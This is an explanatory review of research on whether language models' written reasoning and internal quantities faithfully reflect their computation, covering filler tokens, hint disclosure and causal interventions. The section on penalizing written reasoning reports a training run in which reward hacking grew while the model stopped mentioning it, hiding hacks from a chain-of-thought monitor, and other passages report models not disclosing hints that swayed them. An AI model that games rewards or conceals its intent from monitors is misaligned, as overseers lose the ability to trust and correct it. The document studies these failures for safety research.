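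The gains over the untrained model look inflated. The untrained model scored 21.4% on MMLU, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. In one GSM8K example, it ran out of tokens after setting up an equation, while the trained model reached the answer. Part of the improvement therefore comes from learning to finish within the token limit.

To test how much the answers depended on the text, Viteri and colleagues deleted parts of it or replaced characters and digits. On average, accuracy fell further for the model that could not see the question than for the one that could, by 25.0 points on ARC-Challenge, 11.2 on SVAMP and about 5 on GSM8K and MMLU. This is unsurprising, because only the second model could go back to the question. On addition, however, both models lost about half of their correct answers when a fifth of the characters were replaced, so the unrestricted model relied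 on its written sums even though it could see the original numbers.

### Sufficient text that explains little

Removing the question means that information about it can reach the answer only through the reasoning text. But if the model could solve a problem while reading it, it could write just the answer, without any reasoning, and still receive the full reward. Viteri and colleagues acknowledge that their design makes the text sufficient for the answer but does not guarantee that the text mirrors the model's computation.

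They consider this unlikely because their model can't solve hard problems before it starts writing. That is plausible for an 8-billion-parameter model adding 15 numbers, but less so for stronger models. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) made 13 models answer without written reasoning. GPT-5.5 solved 99.8% of problems with five to seven nested arithmetic operations and 98.5% of four-digit multiplications. On such problems, a model trained with the question removed would not need to write out the steps.

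A text can also carry information in its choice between equally natural phrasings. The penalty discourages elaborate codes, but one such choice is enough to encode a yes-or-no answer. Viteri and colleagues report that as Llama's training progressed, other models also became better at predicting the GSM8K answers from its texts. These included GPT-2, a small 2019 model that is unlikely to decode anything sophisticated. This makes a private code improbable, but it does not show that the steps describe how Llama found the answer. One of its texts on the addition task includes "The answer is 761", which would help any model predict the answer.

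### Computing over meaningless tokens

Text can help a model even when its words have nothing to do with the problem. Researchers study this by placing filler tokens, such as a row of dots, between the question and the answer. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues found that filler did not help the language models of the time. Pfau and colleagues showed in 2024 that small transformers could learn to use filler, but only with training designed for it. Ryan Greenblatt found in 2025 that recent large models benefit without such training.

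Baherwani and colleagues used the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler. With it, Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 45.8% to 57.0% on the nested arithmetic and from 71.8% to 81.8% on multiplication. DeepSeek V3.2 gained 7.3 points on multiplication but nothing on nested arithmetic, and GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on multiplication. The gains were small compared with those from written reasoning.

Some of the benefit of filler may not come from extra computation about the question. In one test on Qwen3-235B, filler still helped when its positions could not use any information from the question. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that the filler may change how the model distributes its attention.

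Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found more direct evidence of computation in DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. One task was to add two numerical facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten (74) and carbon (6). They applied the model's output layer to its internal states at the dots, which shows which tokens each state favors. The first number tended to appear at the early dots and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer when the model answered correctly, but was missing when it answered wrongly, even though both numbers were still there.

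They then tested whether the model used these states. For questions that added a number to a single fact, they replaced the stored attention keys and values at the dots with those from a question about a different fact. The answer to the other question rose from 96th to 11th place among the model's candidates, so the states at the dots do influence the answer, but the model gave the other question's answer only 13% of the time.

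DeepSeek V3's accuracy on systems of equations rose from 31% to 61% with filler dots. The intermediate values were spread over the dots in the order they normally form across the layers of a single pass. With written reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. Filler therefore seems to give the model more room for the computation it would do anyway. It does not feed results back into the first layer, as written steps do.

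Someone who only reads the output can't learn anything about the computation from a row of dots. With access to the internal states, Brauer and colleagues used a language model to interpret the decoded tokens and recovered the intermediate values in 82% to 94% of cases. Their tasks had simple, easily recognized intermediate values, so recovering them may be harder for less structured problems.

Dots alone would be useless to a model that can no longer see the question, because they are the same for every question. But if the model worked out 80 while processing the dots and then wrote "80", the text would be enough to answer from. Ordinary sentences might serve the same purpose as dots while looking like an explanation. Baherwani and colleagues did not test this possibility. To make reasoning more efficient, other researchers train models to reason in tokens that people cannot read, as in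 *Thinking Without Words* (2026).

### Which steps look important and which are

Even when reasoning is written in ordinary sentences about the problem, it may be hard to tell which of them mattered. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measure a step's importance by resampling. They cut the reasoning off before the step and again after it, let the model continue 50 times from each point, and record the share of continuations that reach the original answer. The step's importance is the difference between the two shares.

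In one geometry solution, two steps used similar words to raise the possibility of a mistake. The first, about the problem setup, changed nothing. The second, about the coordinates of a point, uncovered a sign error and raised the share from about 52% to 94%.

Du and colleagues called a step consequential if it changed the share by more than 10 percentage points. Only 1.8% of the steps written by Qwen3-1.7B in its ordinary mode met this standard. They then asked language models, not people, to rate the steps from the text. The best of these judges scored far below the limit set by sampling noise. Models that they trained for the task did better, but mainly on solutions that ended in a wrong answer. The table covers the 0.5% of steps that the trained models ranked highest:

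| Final answer | Highest-ranked steps that were consequential | Approximate limit from noise |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 55% to 60% | 61% |
| Right | 8% to 16% | 72% |

The consequential step may be easier to identify in wrong solutions because it is often the one that states the answer. In right solutions, the text apparently gives little indication of which steps were consequential.

A step with no measured importance can still be necessary. If a model writes "3 × 4 = 12" in every continuation, writing it once does not change the chance of reaching the answer, but changing the 12 to 13 might. The rarity of consequential steps therefore does not mean that models could do without the rest. Du and colleagues acknowledge this difference. They also measured only models with at most 8 billion parameters, mostly on mathematics.

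### Mentioning a hint and using it

A more common test of stated reasoning adds a hint to the prompt, such as an expert's opinion that the answer is B. Researchers select the cases where the hint changed the model's answer and check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that models could write plausible reasoning that left out the prompt features that had biased them. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues found that reasoning models often failed to mention the hints they relied on. According to Brauer and colleagues, the models often mentioned the hints less than 20% of the time, though the rate was much higher in some settings.

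Newer models have acknowledged hints more often. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested 12 models and found that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 cases where the hint had influenced the answer. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. But a second way of grading the same responses gave an average of 82.6%, so differences of a few points between studies could come from the grading method alone.

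These tests measure disclosure, which is different from whether the hint acted through the text. Take the earlier problem about the pens, with the professor's wrong guess of 8 in the prompt:

- The guess leads the model to write "3 × 4 = 13, and 13 − 5 = 8", and it answers 8 because of these steps. The text carries the whole effect of the hint but does not mention it.
- The model writes "The professor guessed 8, so the answer is 8", but would have answered 8 whatever it wrote. The text mentions the hint but does not carry its effect.

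In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted reasoning into models' own reasoning text. The insertions reliably changed the models' answers, but the models seldom mentioned them when explaining those answers, and did so even less often when the inserted reasoning was extreme.

Du and colleagues found evidence of the opposite gap. They asked Qwen3-1.7B to judge 100 stories about personal conflicts in which most people considered the writer to be in the wrong. The model judged the writer not to be in the wrong 95% of the time when given a hint saying so, and 37% of the time without it. With the hint, the share of responses with at least one consequential step fell from 58% to 15%. The hint had usually settled the answer before the model began to write, so even a sentence acknowledging the hint would not have changed the answer.

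Disclosure still helps someone monitoring a model, because it reveals an influence they might otherwise miss. But a high disclosure rate doesn't show that the rest of the reasoning produced the answer.

### Penalizing the written reasoning

If monitors can detect misbehavior in a model's reasoning, developers may be tempted to penalize it there. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), part of the safety work that Dragan and Popa (2026) introduce in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, analyzes a small training run in which a penalty for shortcuts reached the written reasoning. The run was separate from any production model. The shortcuts were reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the task as intended.

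*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results. During training, features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common, while terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, so anyone who judged the run by the model's words would have concluded that hacking was declining. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

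Suppose, roughly, that the number of hacks also rose by 26%. For every 100 hacks at the start, 11 were silent and 89 open. By the end there would be 126, with 46 silent and 80 open. Silent hacks would have quadrupled, while open ones would have fallen by only a tenth. Most hacks still appeared in the model's reasoning, so it remained useful to a monitor, but much less reliable.

In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This supports Google's conclusion that the pressure caused the decline, although the evidence comes from one small run. The result also fits an earlier finding by Bowen Baker and colleagues (2025) that strong training against a monitor can teach a model to hide its intent.

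A penalty on the reasoning reduces hacking only if the model needs to write about a hack in order to carry it out, and here it often didn't need to. Training removed the visible sign of the behavior more readily than the behavior itself, as it did when Pruthi and colleagues penalized attention to gendered words. In both cases, the exposed quantity became a worse guide to the model.

Penalizing a model's reasoning text does not always lead it to hide information there. Baherwani and colleagues trained Qwen3-235B on pairs of mathematics problems and penalized it when its reasoning about the first problem contained material relevant to the second. The model wrote empty text for the first problem and still solved 96.5% of the second problems. Replacing the empty text with a single random token did not lower its accuracy, so the model did not need anything in that text. But it could still write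 separate reasoning for the second problem, so it had little need to hide information in its text for the first.

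## How interventions test an exposed quantity, and when they mislead

Overwriting an attention weight, correcting a concept and patching a reasoning token are all interventions on one of the network's internal values.

### The procedure

Suppose a hospital's model predicts how many days a patient will stay and displays a severity score. For patient A, it shows a severity of 1 and predicts 10 days. For patient B, it shows a severity of 2 and predicts 20 days. A doctor assumes that severity explains the difference. The test has five steps:

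1. State the claim: the severity score accounts for the whole difference between the two predictions.
2. Write down what the claim predicts. Giving patient A the severity score of patient B should raise the prediction from 10 days to 20.
3. Run the model on patient A, but replace the score with the one from patient B. Everything else the model has computed about patient A stays the same, and only the steps that use the score run again.
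4. Compare. If the model now predicts 14 days, the score accounts for 4 of the 10 days, or 40%.
5. Reverse the test by running the model on patient B with the score of patient A. Compared with the original run on patient A, this changes everything except the score. If the model predicts 16 days, then 6 of the 10 days, or 60%, bypass the score.

A model that computes 4s + 6r, where s is the severity and r stands for everything else in the record, would give these results if both s and r rise from 1 to 2. One pair of patients is weak evidence, so researchers average over many pairs. They also replace unrelated values to see how much any replacement disturbs the output.

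Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that if the input can affect the output only through the replaced values, replacing all of them produces exactly the total effect. In a strict bottleneck model, giving patient A every score of patient B must therefore produce 20 days, and any other result means there is a bypass or an error in the code. Replacing only some of the values can change the output by more than the total effect. In one language model, swapping the internal states at two words of a movie review moved the output by about 120% of the total effect.

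The replacement value should come from a real input. Some researchers use zero or an average instead, but *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) cites the objection that both can be too far from the values a network produces.

### Redundancy and interaction

Suppose an output y is on whenever m₁ or m₂ is on, and both are on. Removing m₁ changes nothing, and neither does removing m₂, but removing both turns the output off. Someone who tested them one at a time would conclude that neither matters. Starting with both off gives the opposite result, because switching on either one is enough. With an AND rule, the two directions trade places:

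| Rule | Effect of removing m₁ when both are on | Effect of adding m₁ when both are off | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| m₁ OR m₂ | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| m₁ AND m₂ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ½m₁ + ½m₂ | ½ | ½ | 0 |

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses AND and OR structures to explain why removing components and adding them find different parts of a circuit. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) extends this to networks that also contain additive structures. Both methods find every part of the additive structures, but only removal finds every part of the AND structures and only adding finds every part of the OR structures, so a complete search needs both.

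*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) argues that redundancy is very common in neural networks, since researchers can prune a model without much loss in performance. Some components are backups that take over only when another fails.

The last column of the table comes from Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*. For a component m₁ and everything around it, m₂, they define

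interaction = y(both on) − y(only m₁ on) − y(only m₂ on) + y(both off)

The effect of removing m₁ equals the effect of adding it plus the interaction. The total effect is the sum of the effects of adding m₁ alone and adding m₂ alone, plus the interaction. For the OR rule, the total effect is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Pearl's aspirin patient follows the AND rule, where the whole effect is interaction.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction depends on how far the new input moves the component, how far it moves everything else, and how curved the later computation is. If the later computation only adds the two contributions, the interaction is zero. In a concept model with a linear label predictor, the concepts therefore do not interact in the score for each class.

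To find out how common interaction is, researchers ranked the attention heads of language models by the effect of removing each one, then by the effect of adding it. Without interaction, the two rankings would have a correlation of 1. In GPT-2 small, the correlation was 0.996 for verb agreement, where the two inputs differed in one word, but about 0.51 on two tasks with less similar inputs. It fell as low as 0.10 in a larger GPT-2 model. Interaction was practically absent from 99 of 129 small transformers compiled from known programs to test interpretability methods. A method can therefore do well on such benchmarks and still fail on a trained model.

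Vaidyanathan and colleagues then reexamined a well-studied task in GPT-2 small, which is to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to" with the right name. An earlier study had identified 26 of the model's 144 attention heads as the circuit for this task. Interaction explains several odd results:

- The head with the largest effect when added, 2.58, had an interaction of −2.28. Removing it therefore had an effect of only 0.29, which put it in 12th place.
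- Four backup heads ranked between 4th and 12th by adding, but between 15th and 128th by removal.
- Nine heads that help detect the repeated name all ranked in the top 26 by removal. Eight of them were outside the top 26 by adding, because they need other heads to be active too.
- Removing all 144 heads did less damage than removing only the 26 in the circuit, 3.68 compared with 4.75. The other heads helped by 1.44 while the circuit was intact, but pushed toward the wrong name once it was gone.

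A negative interaction does not identify which components are redundant with each other. Three of the four backup heads had about the same effect whether or not the heads they supposedly back up were present. Finding which heads are actually redundant requires removing them in groups, and 144 heads form 10,296 pairs even before counting larger groups.

### Values the network never produces

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that several common interventions create internal states unlike any that occur naturally. Many are harmless because the later layers ignore the difference. But some activate a part of the network that no real input uses, as in a small example that they constructed. Four internal values feed three units:

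- u₁ = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- u₂ = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)
- u₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network adds up the three units and chooses class A if the sum is positive. A common intervention adds the difference between the class averages, here (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to an input of class B:

| Internal values (h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄) | u₁, u₂, u₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Class A, first input: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
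| Class A, second input: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, first input: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Class B, second input: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| First B input after the intervention: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B input after the intervention: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |

The intervention changes both B inputs to class A, as intended. It changes the first through u₃, which is zero for every natural input, and the second through u₁, which real A inputs also use. The same intervention can therefore succeed in a natural way on one input and an unnatural way on another. The example also shows that replacing values with averages can mislead. The average of the two A inputs is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which gives a sum of 0, so the network would assign this average to class B.

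The risk is greater when researchers use training to find which part of a state to replace. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a network in which one unit varies with the input but isn't connected to the output, while another can affect the output but never varies. Replacing a mixture of the two changes the output, although neither takes part in the normal computation. The paper's test for this is to remove the disconnected part from the mixture and check whether the effect stays about the same.

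An intervention can also mislead when its effect is large. Tanyel and Ayvaz studied distributed alignment search, which trains a direction in the internal state so that swapping states along it produces the desired output. On movie reviews, swapping along one such direction moved the outputs of six small models by 2 to 4.8 times the total effect, which is the effect of swapping the whole state. The effects of perpendicular parts add up approximately to the total effect, so one part can exceed the total only if the rest pushes the output the opposite way. When the researchers trained the direction to match the total effect rather than to maximize the probability of the desired answer, most of the excess disappeared, because it had come from the training objective.

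In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) measured how often interventions succeed by an unnatural route. They added hidden pathways to four language models. None of their test prompts activated these pathways, so switching them off revealed which interventions had depended on them. When the models chose between "he" and "she", distributed alignment search found the hidden pathways easily. When the pathways pushed individual units outside their normal range, they were responsible for 81% to 100% of the method's successes. Distance from natural states did not identify these cases, because successes through a hidden pathway tended to be closer to natural states than genuine successes were on this task.

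In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended on units outside their normal range, and none did when the whole state came from another input. These low rates are only partly reassuring, because the check detected 80% to 94% of planted cases in which single units left their range but at most 2.6% of those in which only the combination of values was unnatural. In one exception to the low rates, about 30% of successes on verb agreement in an unmodified Qwen2.5-7B looked suspicious when Liu and Chen kept the search away from the model's most important directions.

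A built-in concept score has an advantage here because nobody has to search for it. But editing several scores can still create a combination that no photograph would produce, such as a crow's wings with a duck's feet.

### When setting one concept moves another

An intervention can also affect more than the concept it is labeled with. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They then used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal state into many features that are mostly zero, to find the feature most correlated with each concept. On standard correlation measures, most features responded to only one concept.

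They then set each feature to five times its highest normal value and used probes on the last layer to see which concepts changed. They scored selectivity as the change in the intended concept divided by the total change in unrelated ones. Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84 across models and autoencoder types, so the unintended changes together usually exceeded the intended one. The intended change could still be the largest single one, because the total covers several concepts.

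When Mueller and colleagues set two features at once, the result was almost exactly the sum of the two separate effects, so interaction between the features does not explain these side effects. A feature for science can shift sentiment on its own. Some of the spillover may come from setting features to extreme values that never occur in normal use. It is also unclear from the experiment whether the feature itself contains information about sentiment or later layers derive sentiment from the subject.

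### Removing a relationship from a forecast

The interventions described so far measure changes in a model's output. In *Beyond Coefficients*, Kuskova and colleagues propose forecast-necessity testing, which measures changes in accuracy instead. They trained a neural additive model on data from 1990 to 2019 for 16 indicators of democracy in 139 countries, then used it to forecast the indicators for 2020 to 2024. To test a relationship between two indicators, they set one's contribution to the other's forecast to zero and left the rest of the model unchanged. They then used a standard statistical test to check whether the forecast errors had grown.

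The model gives each relationship a score for how much its contribution varies. Two relationships in the forecast of voting rights ended up in the opposite order from their scores:

| Source | Score | Increase in average squared error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal access to power | 0.0065 | 0.0000026 | 0.154 |
| Equal protection | 0.0056 | 0.0000176 | 0.000000015 |

Kuskova and colleagues conclude that equal protection is necessary for the forecast and equal access is not, even though equal access has the larger score. The example shows that a large contribution does not always improve a forecast, but "necessary" is too strong. Removing equal protection raised the average squared error of about 0.577 by only about 0.003%. With data from 139 countries, the test can detect a difference too small to matter. The two scores are also close, and the paper reports only this pair.

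They suggest that contributions like equal access can be redundant because other indicators contain the same information. But the model is not retrained in this test, so its other parts cannot compensate, and removing equal access shifts each forecast by exactly its contribution. The average error stays almost the same only because these shifts reduce the error on some forecasts about as much as they increase it on others. A contribution can therefore fail the test even though the model uses it in every forecast. The test measures whether a contribution is useful for predicting the world, not whether it carries the model's computation.

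### What a claim should specify

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that many of these mistakes come from vague claims. They want researchers to specify three things. For "the wing score explains why the model predicted a crow", these might be:

- The target quantity: the average change in the probability of "crow" when the wing score changes.
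- The interventions allowed: replacing the score with one from another test photograph.
- The alternatives that the evidence leaves open: other scores, or a path around the scores, might be enough to produce the same prediction.

They also distinguish three levels of evidence, following Pearl. If a layer's values predict when a language model will refuse a request, that is only an association. If changing the values changes how often the model refuses, that is evidence about an intervention on the tested prompts, but it does not show that this layer is the only mechanism for refusal or that the result applies to new prompts. The highest level concerns what would have happened on one particular prompt if the values had been different.

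In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. That share depends on how one reads words such as "encodes". Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that such wording may be a convention of the field and not a causal claim.

The most serious objection is that practical success may be enough. Neel Nanda and others argue that researchers should judge a method by how well it does on tasks close to their real goal. A doctor who can lower a wrong severity score and get a better prediction may not care whether some other internal value would have worked as well. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task is informative about new situations only if it rules out explanations that would pass the test and fail later. They cite probes that stopped working when the data changed.

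Their reply is sound, but stating a claim's assumptions does not make them true. Testing a method in the setting where people will use it gives more direct evidence than a theorem whose assumptions researchers can't check. The case for the stricter standard is strongest when no such test is possible, such as when predicting how a model will behave in an emergency that nobody can stage.

Tanyel and Ayvaz measured exact effects for individual pairs of inputs by rerunning the network with a changed internal state. So Joshi and colleagues are also too pessimistic when they describe claims about what a model would have done on the same prompt as largely unverifiable. It is still hard to know which internal change corresponds only to a concept such as harmfulness.

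Interventions on a single network cannot establish uniqueness, so the table also includes other kinds of tests:

| Question | Test and what counts as a pass | What a pass supports | What a fail supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route | Replace the quantity and keep the rest: the output changes as predicted | The quantity influences the output by this amount on these inputs, provided the new state is natural | The claimed effect is wrong, or redundancy hides it; test the other direction and groups |
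| Route | Change the rest and keep the quantity: the output stays the same | The rest has no effect alone, but may matter in combination with the quantity | Something bypasses the quantity, provided the mixed state is natural |
| Neither route nor content directly | Remove a contribution: forecasts get worse | The contribution improves accuracy on these data | It does not measurably improve accuracy, but the model may still use it |
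| Content | Set one concept: other concepts stay the same | The change is selective among the concepts measured | The quantity contains other concepts, or later layers infer them |
| Content | Measure leakage: the score holds no more than its label | No extra information of the kind measured | Extra information is present, but the model may not use it |
| Uniqueness | Check the rank condition: it holds | Unlimited data would determine the coefficients if the form of the model is right | Other coefficients fit the data equally well |
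| Uniqueness | Train again from a second seed: the value is the same | The value may be unique, or both runs may share a bias | At least one run is wrong, or the data do not determine the value |
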